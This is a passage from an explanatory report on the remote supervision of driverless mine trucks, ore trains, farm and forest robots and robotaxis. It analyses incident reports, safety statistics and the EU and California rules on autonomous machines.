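WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision that began with a routine order during a night shift at an open-pit mine. A control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to get into position under an excavator. The intersection and loop were in the control system, but nobody had marked or signposted the intersection on the ground or told other drivers what it was for.

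The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know that the truck was about to turn across the road, and tried to swerve after realising this. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

A truck travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 2 m/s², the gentle rate assumed in the earlier stopping examples, needs about 31 metres to stop after its brakes engage. The oncoming cart was also closing the gap. A control room operator who saw the danger at that moment would have had even less time to react than the truck's computer.

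The operator could have prevented the collision only before giving the order, and the control system showed the road as open. A faster link or closer attention to the screen would not have revealed that the signs were missing. WorkSafe WA blames inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the system. The mine had relied on a display in the water cart to show its driver the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path. While driving a heavy vehicle at night, the driver had to keep checking a screen for a turn that nothing on the road suggested.

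Pascoe and colleagues report that after this collision, the system at Western Australian mines began predicting where crewed vehicles were heading, so that a truck could slow down before its path crossed theirs. This helps when the crewed vehicle has working equipment and keeps to a predictable course, but somebody still has to make the physical mine match the virtual one.

### Trucks that had stopped but were not safe

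A few years later, two workers tried to board a pair of driverless trucks that they believed were out of action. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) traces the episode to the failure of a communications trailer that provided wireless coverage for part of a mine. When the trucks stopped, the control team assumed that they had lost their connection, and the mine sent operators to recover them manually.

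The two trucks were still connected. Other vehicles nearby had lost communication, so the system had projected a safety bubble around each of those vehicles, a zone that driverless trucks must not enter. The two trucks were waiting in what the system called exception mode, and looked just like trucks that had stopped for good.

Staff believed that no truck in the area could resume work, so they gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles that had lost contact. When somebody deactivated the last one, the bubble that had kept the trucks waiting disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward to carry out their previous orders. One worker climbed into a cab and took control, while the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

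The trucks had status lights that showed their mode, but the workers did not check them. The trucks also could not detect a person about to climb aboard. DMIRS lists among the causes that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and that earlier communication faults may have made people less wary. It asks mines to define which conditions make a truck safe to approach, and to make those conditions recognisable in the field.

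A truck that stops for an obstacle should move off by itself once the obstacle clears, so that the control room does not have to restart it every time a vehicle passes. But automatic restarting is dangerous when somebody is standing on the truck's ladder, so a mine also needs a separate state in which the truck cannot restart until a person releases it. The mine in Incident 286 had such a state, called suspension, but nobody had put the trucks into it.

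Australia's Mining Monthly describes a similar accident in Queensland. An excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab during a communications failure. The link returned while the operator was on the way back, and a driverless truck lined up for loading reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The Queensland inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after an outage. In both cases, the danger came when the machines could move again after everyone had got used to them standing still.

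### Wet roads and sudden stops

Unlike a human driver, the driverless trucks at the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied could not detect that a road was wet. They relied on traction control and on people imposing a lower speed limit in the affected area.

In 2019, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine as a fast-moving weather system passed through. An empty truck lost its grip and slid into the path of a loaded one. The speeds were low, about 14 and 27 km/h, and no one was hurt. BHP told the regulator, DMIRS, that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather had arrived so suddenly. DMIRS ordered improvements while it investigated, and said that operators of such systems must verify local conditions. Doing so is harder from a control room in Perth than at the mine.

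The operator could have helped only before the truck began to slide. After that, a stop command would have been useless because the brakes no longer had enough grip. Weather radar and rain gauges could warn the control room earlier, or the system could lower the speed limit automatically and leave a person to raise it again. Lowering the limit automatically would reduce production on days when the rain missed the mine, but it would not require anyone to react in time.

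Stopping could itself send a truck out of its lane. Lane breaches were the most common driverless incident in the records that Pascoe and colleagues analysed, with 190 cases. Wet roads, sudden obstacle detections and lost communication all contributed. In the early years, a truck travelling at 60 km/h would also brake abruptly on reaching a 20 km/h zone. To stop safely, a truck therefore needs a road with enough grip for hard braking, and rain can remove that grip for much of the fleet at once.

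### The ore train that rolled away

The best-documented emergency in a Pilbara control centre involved a train that normally had a driver. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the national accident investigator, reconstructed it in *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022). The controllers in Perth could set the train's route and the signals ahead of it but could not apply its brakes, so they had much less control over it than a mine has over its driverless trucks.

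On 5 November 2018 the BHP train was taking ore to Port Hedland with 268 loaded cars and four locomotives. It weighed about 42,500 tonnes and was nearly 2.9 kilometres long. Each car had conventional air brakes with an added electronic system, and a cable along the train carried the system's commands. Shortly before 03:40 a connector in this cable came apart. The cars braked automatically, and the train stopped on a 1.5% downhill slope.

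The electronic device on each disconnected car was now running on its own battery, and its designers had set it to shut down after 60 minutes and release the brake. The driver could have secured the train by moving the brake handle to its emergency position, which would have let the air out of the brake pipe and applied the conventional brakes too. The driver got out to apply handbrakes without doing this.

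BHP's instructions included the step but did not make its importance clear. Other drivers had missed it in similar situations, according to the ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022). The table summarises the ATSB's account of the next hour and three-quarters.

| Time | On the railway | In the Perth control centre |
|---|---|---|
| 03:40 | The train comes to a halt | The controller blocks the neighbouring track and calls out a maintenance crew |
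| 03:53 | The driver starts applying handbrakes, car by car | The controller checks in by radio every ten minutes |
| 04:22 | The crew arrives, but at an empty train on the next track | The controller tells the crew to start from the rear |
| 04:38 | The brakes release on most of the cars, and the train soon rolls | The display begins to show the train's movement |
| 04:44 | The train is doing about 50 km/h | The driver of the empty train reports it by radio |
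| 04:46 | The runaway's driver gets through by radio | The controller has set a signal ahead to red |
| 05:02 | The train is still running | The controller learns that the crew has put handbrakes on the wrong train |
| 05:09 | The train crosses a public road at about 128 km/h, after reaching 162 | The controllers still hope that it will stop on a hill |
| 05:20 | The train is gaining speed downhill again | The controllers set crossovers to derail it |
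| 05:26 | The train leaves the track at 144 km/h | |

The train ran about 91 kilometres on a line where the speed limit for loaded trains was 60 km/h. The derailment destroyed 245 ore cars, two locomotives and two kilometres of track, but no one was injured.

BHP staff told the investigators that, even on the right train, the crew could not have applied enough handbrakes to prevent the runaway in the 16 minutes between its arrival and the release of the brakes. A controller could have prevented the runaway much earlier by asking about the position of the brake handle while the driver was still in the cab, but the procedure did not require this. BHP has since required drivers to complete a form and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab.

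### What the controllers could still do

Once the train was rolling, the controllers first tried to stop it with a red signal. The ATSB's *Runaway loaded ore train M02712* (2019) explains why this failed. Transponders on the track pass information to the locomotive, whose automatic protection system sends a braking request if the train exceeds its limits. The system had already sent a request when it detected the roll-away, and it sent more when the train passed the red signal and when it went too fast. These requests all went to the electronic brakes, which had shut down on most of the cars, and the protection system could not release the air from the brake pipe by itself.

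The controllers could then wait or wreck the train. Other drivers advised them that it would stop on the rising track towards Woodstock, and waiting might have saved the train and the line. The train slowed, but not enough to stop. Ignoring friction, a train moving at speed v can coast up to a height of v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 162 km/h this is about 103 metres. With a reliable speed reading and a height profile of the line, controllers could have checked the drivers' advice in a minute or two, although drag from the few working brakes would have made the answer approximate.

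Beyond the hill, the track descended towards Port Hedland. The controllers derailed the train at a crossover about 119 kilometres from the port by switching it from one track to the other at 144 km/h. At that speed, it would have reached the port in about 50 minutes. This was a crude way to stop the train, but it let the controllers choose a place far from the town. They had also told the drivers of three trains ahead to stop, get out and move to safety. The runaway passed one of these trains on the neighbouring track at about 130 km/h.

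Waiting was risky because the train meanwhile went over a public level crossing and under two bridges carrying another company's railway. A derailment there could have damaged the bridges, but BHP's staff did not warn that railway's controllers. The emergency procedures covered derailments and obstructions at the bridges but did not require a call about a runaway. BHP's staff had time to call, since about 40 minutes passed between the driver's emergency call and the derailment.

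Forty minutes is very long compared with the half-second delays in remote driving. The link to the signals and points worked throughout, and the controllers knew about the runaway within minutes, but they had no command that could stop the train without destroying it. The remotely driven Dutch train braked automatically when its link failed, as BHP's did when its cable parted. According to the ATSB's findings, such a brake must also hold until people have secured the train.

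### A driverless train and a row of wagons

On 13 May 2024 one of Rio Tinto's driverless trains ran into stationary wagons about 80 kilometres from Karratha. The company said no one was hurt, Reuters reported in *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* (2024). The collision damaged 22 wagons and three locomotives. OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* reports that it was the third incident involving a Rio Tinto train in the Pilbara within twelve months.

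The only detailed public explanation is the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024). In its account, the events begin the previous evening, when a driverless train applies too much power over a crest and breaks in two. A locomotive with drivers aboard takes the front part away. Another waits to collect the remaining 222 loaded cars, and needs the control centre's permission, called an "On-Site" override, to approach them.

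The union believes a controller sent this override to the wrong train, a loaded driverless one coming from the south. The override was meant for a locomotive with a driver, who would have 30 seconds to respond before the brakes came on and would then stop short of the wagons. The loaded train had no driver to notice the error. A supervisor must approve each override before the controller can send it, so if the union is right, two people missed the mistake. A second check adds little protection if both people make the same mistake about which train is which.

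The union says a mayday call warned of a possible collision at about 00:10 and the impact came at about 00:23. Somebody apparently foresaw the collision some 13 minutes ahead, but the union does not explain why the train did not stop in time.

Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* reports that a Rio Tinto spokesperson said there were no people in the vicinity. The union says six workers were on or beside the wagons. The two accounts may be compatible, because the train hit the southern end of a row of wagons roughly two kilometres long and the workers were at the northern end. Distance alone did not make them safe, because a heavy impact can push a whole row of wagons forward and a crew repairing a broken train may have to work anywhere along it.

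Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) cites a newspaper report that the company suspended the override procedure during its investigation. The suspension fits the union's account but does not prove it, since a careful company might suspend any procedure under suspicion. Rio Tinto said after its reviews that it was confident its signalling, driverless system and operating procedures were safe. The national rail regulator opened an investigation, but the ATSB did not follow up the case, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. There is therefore no public ATSB reconstruction like the one for BHP's runaway train, and the wrong-train explanation remains an allegation.

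If it is correct, the collision resembles Incident 226. In both, a person in a control room gave an order that the system accepted, and a driverless machine carried it out where a driver might have objected.

### How much safer are the trucks?

Pascoe and colleagues compared crewed and driverless trucks at one Western Australian mine as the mine switched from one to the other between the financial years 2014 and 2018. They sorted 998 truck incidents from the mine's safety database by type and by the hazard involved.

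| | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours driven | 968 | 866 |
| Most common incident | Injury to the driver (136) | Truck leaves its lane (190) |
| Next most common | Another machine strikes the truck (135) | System detects a possible collision path (135) |
| Most common hazard | Driver unaware of the situation (140) | Road conditions (116) |
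| Incidents in which somebody was hurt in or at the truck | 136 | 3 |

The last row contains the best evidence for automation. The hours implied by the study's rates give about 233 injury incidents per million hours with crewed trucks and 6 with driverless ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Driverless trucks eliminate the harm to drivers' backs, necks and shoulders caused by heavy loading, rough roads and long hours in the seat.

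The difference in total incidents is only about 11%, and with counts of this size it could plausibly be due to chance. The totals also count very different events equally, such as a possible collision path that the system detected and dealt with and a driver's neck injury. Software can record every lane breach, but a driver who strays briefly over a line may never report it, so the driverless trucks could look worse than they are.

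By contrast, the mine's own labels lowered the figures. When the researchers first searched the database for health and safety incidents, they missed some truck incidents they already knew about. A significant portion of the driverless incidents were labelled "financial" instead of "safety", presumably because a collision between empty vehicles damages only property. Counting only the "safety" incidents would have missed warnings of danger to people, since a truck that slides out of its lane when nobody is nearby might do the same when a water cart is passing.

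*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, judges that driverless trucks have a markedly lower collision risk than crewed ones, citing a fall of more than 90% in truck incidents at Jimblebar over the four years spanning the switch to driverless trucks. The figure appears to come from research in which the yearly rate fell from 589 to 51 incidents per million hours.

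Those yearly rates peak at 858, so they cannot produce the paper's average of 921 for the whole period. The two calculations must use different hours or different incidents. Until somebody resolves this, the 90% fall is weak support for any claim about driverless trucks, especially as the direct comparison between the two kinds of truck shows a much smaller gap. The study also ended before the 2019 collision at Jimblebar.

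Caterpillar, which makes many of the trucks, reports no lost-time injuries in 90 million miles of driverless operation by a fleet of more than 550, according to *When Robots Collide* (2025), published by the industry website OpenAutonomy. This is a good record, though it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one injury per 30 million miles. Comparing it with crewed trucks would require their injury rate per mile under similar conditions, using the same definition of an injury.

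Public records rarely allow such a comparison. The official reports on Incidents 226 and 286 omit the mine, the company, the maker of the trucks and the number of hours similar trucks had worked without trouble. An outsider can learn from them how a failure happened but cannot calculate how often to expect one. Counts of lost-time injuries can show that people rarely get hurt, but they exclude near misses such as Incident 286, in which a worker had to step out of the path of a moving truck.

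## Farm and forest machines without a driver

A mining company can close its haul roads to outsiders, put a tracking device in every vehicle and build its own radio network. Farm machines may encounter neighbours, walkers, dogs and seasonal workers, none of whom carry trackers. Farm networks are also often poor. *BYON* (Sie, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 30% to 50% of US farmers have little or no broadband on their farms. As the crop grows, a camera view or radio link that worked in May can fail by July. When a machine loses its link, a mine can send a recovery crew, but a farm may have only the farmer, who could be asleep or busy with other work.

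Low speed makes up for some of this, because a slow machine needs little room to stop. Control delay also seems to have little effect on how long farm work takes. Udekwe, Seyyedhasani and Qadri (2025), in *Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management*, simulated a person on foot and a remotely operated robot, each either finding and treating diseased vines or visiting marked zones. The person finished 43% to 48% faster, mainly because the simulated person walked at 1.4 metres per second and the robot moved at 0.9. At equal speeds the gap shrank to between 9% and 12%, and no other factor, including control delay, changed the result by as much as 4 percentage points. The simulation did not measure safety. Udekwe and colleagues conclude that the case for such robots should rest on labour shortages, endurance, consistency or avoiding hazards.

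### A control centre for other people's tractors

Carbon Robotics, a US company that makes laser weeding machines, also markets its products mainly as a response to labour shortages. Its founder, Paul Mikesell, said in AgWeb's *Carbon Robotics adds autonomous tractor solution* that farmers struggle to find drivers, especially for midnight shifts. In 2025 the company launched a kit that lets certain John Deere tractors work without a driver while its own staff monitor them.

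Carbon Robotics' autonomous tractor kit includes cameras, a safety radar, a crash bumper and a box that connects to the tractor's electronics and steers it, according to GeekWire. A Starlink satellite link carries camera, radar and position data to the company's control centre, as Via Satellite (2025) reports. Operators at the centre, in Richland, Washington, can take control of a tractor on a distant farm. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* gives the example of a tractor that stops for a coyote or an irrigation pipe. The remote staff deal with the stoppage while the farmer does something else.

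This arrangement addresses a weakness of earlier systems. According to the launch statement in Precision Farming Dealer, one barrier to driverless tractors is that they often stop and need the farmer. An operator whose job is to answer calls should respond faster than a farmer busy with other work. Carbon Robotics (2025) goes further and claims that its centre "eliminates farmer intervention". That can't be true of every stoppage. A coyote will probably leave, and an operator in Richland may be able to steer round a pipe, but can't pick the pipe up, unblock an implement or pull a tractor out of mud.

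There is little public evidence of how well the service works, and the launch coverage mostly relays the company's description. A buyer would need to know how often the tractors stop, how long staff take to respond, how many tractors each operator watches and how often somebody still has to go out to the field. Without these figures, the company's claim to have the only reliable product can't be verified.

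Splitting the work between a distant centre and a farm also creates a risk that the Pilbara mines have already faced. An operator might restart a stopped tractor just as a farmer walks up to clear a blockage. The farmer and the operator need an agreed way to lock the machine before the farmer approaches, just as mine workers are supposed to lock a driverless truck before boarding it.

### What a sprayer's supervisor needs to see

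*Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Nunoo, 2025), from the University of Manitoba, tested whether live video helps a remote supervisor recognise faults. Nunoo filmed a small sprayer behind a lawn tractor and staged faults such as a clogged nozzle, a boom at the wrong height and a nearly empty tank. Twenty volunteers then supervised the recorded runs in a laboratory.

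Each volunteer used two displays, in random order, for about ten minutes each. Both had gauges, a view of the field ahead, and indicators that turned from green to red when something went wrong. One also had two screens showing the spray from the left and right booms. Each session contained eight faults. The volunteers had to click as soon as they noticed a fault and then choose its name from a list of six.

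| Measure | Indicators and forward view | With boom video added |
|---|---|---|
| Faults correctly identified | 126 of 160 (79%) | 150 of 160 (94%) |
| Average response time | 2.86 s | 3.00 s |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 64 | 80 |

Nunoo measured situation awareness by accuracy and response time. The video improved accuracy significantly, but the small difference in response time could easily be due to chance. An indicator turned red for each fault, so the video probably helped people understand what had gone wrong more than it helped them notice it. The significance test for accuracy treated all 320 answers as independent, although each person gave 16, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

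Every fault in the experiment appeared on the indicators, and some also appeared on the video. Cameras would matter most for faults visible only on video, such as a nozzle that clogs without triggering its sensor, but the experiment included none. The three-second responses came from people who were watching a screen and met a fault every 75 seconds on average. None had farming experience, and the recorded video never froze or arrived late. A farmer who checks a tablet between other jobs would know more about sprayers but might take far longer to notice a fault.

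All the volunteers preferred the display with video, but three-quarters wanted to call it up when needed instead of having it on all the time. A quarter felt that it made the machine's status harder to understand. Video on demand would also suit the many farms whose networks could not carry several continuous streams.

### Robots under the leaves

The network matters most for small robots that drive between rows of maize to measure plants, remove weeds or sow a second crop before the harvest. The robots in Sie and colleagues' study are 40 centimetres tall, and the maize can exceed two metres. Earlier work they cite found that such a robot needed help about every 250 metres, even with advanced row-following software. Usually a person has to walk to the robot and steer it free with a handheld controller.

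If the rows are 75 centimetres apart, a hectare contains about 13 kilometres of them, and a robot that drives along each one and calls for help every 250 metres will call about 53 times. At half a metre per second, it runs for a little over eight minutes between calls. If a person takes five minutes to walk to it and one minute to free it, the fan-out is about two. If the same person can free it from a desk in one minute, the fan-out rises to about nine. The speed and rescue times are assumptions, but they show why these robots might save labour only if they have a remote link.

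Sie and colleagues propose connecting the robots through a private mobile network, with a base station on a tractor or truck that moves to whichever field is in use. A satellite terminal beside the base station connects it to the internet. The satellite terminal they tested weighed 4.2 kilograms, too much for their robots to carry, and could not connect at all from beneath the crop.

Leaves still weaken the signal between the base station and the robot. In the researchers' model for peak-season maize, leaving aside the antenna's direction and other constants, the loss in decibels is

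loss = 20 log₁₀ r + 0.5 r_c

where r is the distance to the robot and r_c is the part of the path that runs through the crop, both in metres. Doubling the distance in open air costs 6 decibels, while every 20 metres of maize costs 10, which leaves a tenth of the power.

If the robot is 100 metres away under two-metre maize and the antenna is five metres up, about 40 metres of the signal's path runs through leaves, and only 1% of the power gets through. Raising the antenna to ten metres halves that stretch and lets through ten times as much power. A mast can also be too tall, because the path gets longer and the robot drops out of the antenna's main beam. Sie and colleagues estimate that adjusting the height would improve the typical signal by about 7.5 decibels and raise download speeds by 28%. They give no such estimate for upload speed, which determines the quality of the remote driver's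 picture.

Compressing video helps it get through the link but removes detail. If a camera produces 15.5 megabits per second and the link carries 12.4, the surplus queues. After five seconds, a second of video is waiting, and the operator sees the robot where it was a second ago. Compressing the video until it fits the link removes the queue. This is consistent with measurements by Sie and colleagues on a link that averaged 12.4 megabits per second, where delay rose sharply once compression fell below a certain level.

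One study found that a person could still drive the robot between rows with the video compressed by 90%, which needed 3.6 megabits per second, and with up to 30% of the frames missing. Within those limits, remote driving worked up to 2 kilometres away in fields without crops, 700 metres early in the season and 200 metres at its peak. At the peak, the base station would therefore cover only a hundredth of the area it covers without crops, and would have to move often.

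These limits apply to getting a robot back between two rows of plants. A picture good enough for that may not be good enough to spot a wire, a fawn or a worker's hand. This may seldom matter for a light, slow robot, but relying on the same compressed picture from a tractor pulling a cultivator would be much harder to justify.

### A walking robot in five forest campaigns

Forests have no crop rows for a robot to follow. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) sent a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms through woods in Finland, Britain and Switzerland to map the trees and measure their trunks. One person set the area to survey and supervised the mission from a laptop. A second person followed the robot with a remote controller and stepped in when it got stuck or was about to hit something.

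The table adds up the results of the 16 missions. The last two columns show the average distance and time per intervention for each campaign. The researchers counted commands given within ten seconds of each other as one intervention.

| Campaign | Distance walked | Interventions | Distance per intervention | Time per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo, Finland, May 2023 | 1,751 m | 26 | 67 m | 2 min 37 s |
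| Wytham Woods, UK, October 2023 | 215 m | 2 | 108 m | 3 min 38 s |
| Forest of Dean, UK, February 2024 | 665 m | 8 | 83 m | 2 min 40 s |
| Wytham Woods, UK, June 2024 | 761 m | 23 | 33 m | 1 min 37 s |
| Stein am Rhein, Switzerland, July 2024 | 728 m | 8 | 91 m | 4 min 33 s |
| All | 4,121 m | 67 | 62 m | 2 min 33 s |

Individual missions varied much more. Three needed no help at all, while in the worst the robot averaged only 16 metres and 45 seconds between interventions. Most interventions required less than 20 seconds or 5 metres of manual driving, and the robot drove itself more than 90% of the time. At this rate, a supervisor would still have to help about 24 times an hour.

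Interventions were most frequent in the June campaign in Wytham Woods, where the undergrowth was about half a metre high. Vegetation is a likely reason, though since October the team had also changed the robot and its walking software and moved to a different part of the wood. The rates also depend on the safety operators, some of whom stepped in sooner than others. The team also chose plots the robot could handle. Much of the Swiss forest was too dense for it, and at Wytham they avoided their earlier site because bushes and metre-high undergrowth had closed it off.

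A remote operator would have had a harder job than the person walking behind. In Finland the robot sank into a bog up to its body, and the team had to end the mission. Mattamala and colleagues say that neither its laser scanner nor a camera could have revealed the hole beforehand, so an operator with a video feed would probably have missed it too. Once the robot had sunk, no command could have lifted it out. The link was also weak, and in the 2024 summer campaigns the team set up a network of radio relays, usually four, so that the person at the laptop could follow the mission.

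### Start, stop and move to safety

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will define what the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may do. It describes a "supervisory function", a device through which a person receives information and alerts from the machine and gives it limited orders. This surveillance is "non permanent", so the supervisor does not have to watch the machine all the time.

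The supervisory function may allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. It must permit these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where, and must warn of present or impending dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

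The machine has to perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. Depending on the risk assessment, it must also work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both. The supervisor is therefore not the main protection for people nearby, which fits the evidence that supervisors' attention lapses easily.

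Some of the wording will be hard to apply. Read literally, the condition about seeing the machine would block even a stop command when the camera fails. A designer could avoid this by making the machine stop automatically as soon as the view is lost. The rule about an inactive function also seems to require a machine to stop when it loses its link, which could happen many times a day on a farm with patchy coverage.

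The three permitted actions appear to exclude remote driving, except to move the machine to a safe position. Under the regulation, a person who guides a machine by remote control is a driver, and remote-controlled machines have their own requirements, such as stopping automatically when no valid signal arrives within a set time. A service like Carbon Robotics', whose operators can take control, might therefore have to meet the rules for both driverless and remote-controlled machines in Europe. Tractors also have separate EU type-approval rules, so the duties for a converted tractor depend on how the two laws interact.

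The requirements for artificial intelligence in these machines are not yet complete. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The existing safety requirements apply in the meantime.

### California keeps the operator at the controls

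California's rule dates from 1977, according to Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*. It requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the operator may leave the driving seat only if the machine goes no faster than 2 mph (3.2 km/h) and the operator stays within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls, can see the machine's path and anyone nearby, and is close enough to stop the machine. These conditions leave little room for a control centre, because having someone walk beside each machine all day saves no labour.

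Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, issued a memo in 2024 that allows driverless farm vehicles only when no workers are in the danger zone, Agri-Pulse reports. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner thinks this permits night work by machines such as the six 900-pound robots that treat vines near Hopland with ultraviolet light. Cal/OSHA had not confirmed that view when The Mendocino Voice reported it, and a person in the field still controls these robots.

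Manufacturers and growers have tried to change the rule since 2019. The state's standards board rejected one petition that year and another, from the tractor maker Monarch, by four votes to three in June 2022, Precision Farming Dealer reported. Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to driverless farm vehicles in August 2024, and the board set up an advisory committee, according to Agri-Pulse. The committee met three times, most recently in August 2025. Staff have since drafted options but not published them. By the end of August 2026 the board had given no formal notice of a new rule, so the 1977 requirement still stood.

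The committee found almost no data on injuries involving driverless tractors, in California or elsewhere. Michael Miiller, a growers' representative on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from Californian workplaces, which the rule makes impossible to collect. The rule may not prevent all data collection, however. Monarch had a temporary exemption for trials, though it laid off 97 workers in November 2025. Tests in empty fields could also measure how often the machines miss a dummy in their path or fail to stop on command. Such tests would be less useful for learning how workers behave around a tractor after months of seeing it stop for them.

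California law protects bystanders by relying on a person close enough to see and stop the machine, which works without a radio link but depends on that person staying alert. EU law lets the person be far away and relies on the machine's own sensors or a barrier, so a sensor that misses a child in tall maize matters much more.

### A phone alert and half an hour's drive

Suppose a tractor sends an alert to the farmer's phone when the farmer is half an hour away and nobody else is closer. If the phone only displays a message, the farmer cannot oversee the tractor until they arrive. If it also shows live pictures and has a working stop button, the farmer can control the tractor's movement from anywhere with a signal. The EU text sets no maximum distance or response time, so a phone with these functions could apparently qualify. In California, it would not satisfy the operator rule while employees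 are working nearby.

When the tractor has already stopped safely, the half-hour wait only reduces its working time. A tractor that stops once every four hours of work and waits 30 minutes each time loses 11% of its time. If a remote operator can restart it in two minutes, the loss is below 1%. A half-hour wait would make less reliable machines useless. A robot that works for eight minutes between calls would stand still for nearly four-fifths of the time, and the forest robot would stand still for more than nine-tenths.

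A fault can do more harm if the machine keeps going. A sprayer moving at 3 metres per second covers 5.4 kilometres in the half hour it takes the farmer to arrive. If one nozzle is clogged and normally treats a strip half a metre wide, more than a quarter of a hectare goes unsprayed. An operator who answered the alert within two minutes and had a stop button could limit the strip to 360 metres. But if the tractor's sensors miss the fault, no alert goes out and the operator doesn't know to stop the machine.

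The alert can also fail to arrive. The farmer and the tractor may be in the same area of poor coverage, so the tractor and the farmer's phone can lose their connections at the same time. A control centre can partly guard against this by raising the alarm when a tractor's regular signal stops, and by calling a second person when the first doesn't answer.

An automatic stop is not always enough in an emergency. A stationary machine can set fire to dry stubble, leak pesticide into a ditch or hold down a person it has struck. The farmer can phone the emergency services, but somebody still has to get there, so a farmer who leaves machines half an hour from help has to plan for what could happen in that time.

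## Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

A driverless taxi that stops at a city junction blocks the buses and ambulances behind it, whereas a tractor that stops in a field only delays the farmer. The taxi may therefore need help quickly even if it has hit nothing. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a far larger fleet than any of the mines described above and has published how many people assist its cars.

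### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines. A specialised American team of assistants deals with collisions, the police and towing.

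Remote assistants do not drive the cars, and nobody watches the cars continuously. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an assistant replies with information or a suggestion that the software may use or reject. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks and compares it to a dispatcher advising a human driver.

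Edward Markey, a US senator, questioned seven companies, including Aurora and Waymo, about their remote staff. According to Waymo's reply, its cars' requests for help range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle, and each type goes only to assistants certified for it. An answer takes seconds on average. The software stays in control while it waits, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to enter it.

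Waymo has 70 remote assistants for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road at once, no more than 2.3% could be receiving help at any moment. Futurism reasonably takes the ratio as support for Waymo's claim that its software is in control the vast majority of the time.

The ratio may have changed since. Waymo operated in six US cities in February and 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If the fleet has grown faster than the staff, each assistant now covers more cars, although better software could offset the extra work by reducing the number of requests per car.

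### What the companies told Senator Markey

The table shows some of what the seven companies disclosed in their letters and later messages to Markey's staff, who published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delays are one-way, so a round trip takes roughly twice as long.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay |
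|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Withheld |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Withheld |
| Waymo | No, apart from one tool for stranded cars | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
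| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 ms |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. May Mobility argued that companies measure help in different ways, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo and Tesla called their figures trade secrets. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The kind of help its cars need has changed, but the amount may not have fallen, because a share can also fall when other requests increase.

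A report from Markey's office criticises Waymo's Philippine centres for their longer delay. The extra 100 milliseconds would matter if the assistants were driving, since a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in that time, but it is trivial for a car waiting at the kerb, because an assistant takes seconds to answer. The report's complaint that these assistants need only a Philippine driving licence is more serious, because someone who misunderstands an American road rule will give the wrong answer however fast the link is. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules.

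Working hours also differ widely. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Research on vigilance supports shorter shifts with regular breaks, though the evidence is weaker for assistants who only answer requests.

Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote assistants are to avoid overloading them. If necessary, it makes fewer taxis available, calls in more staff or transfers requests to another centre.

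### When Tesla's operators drive

Tesla's operators can change a car's route, nudge it a short distance or restart its systems. If nothing else works, they may drive it remotely. An operator can take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and the car then limits the speed to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to Tesla's reply to Markey. Remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

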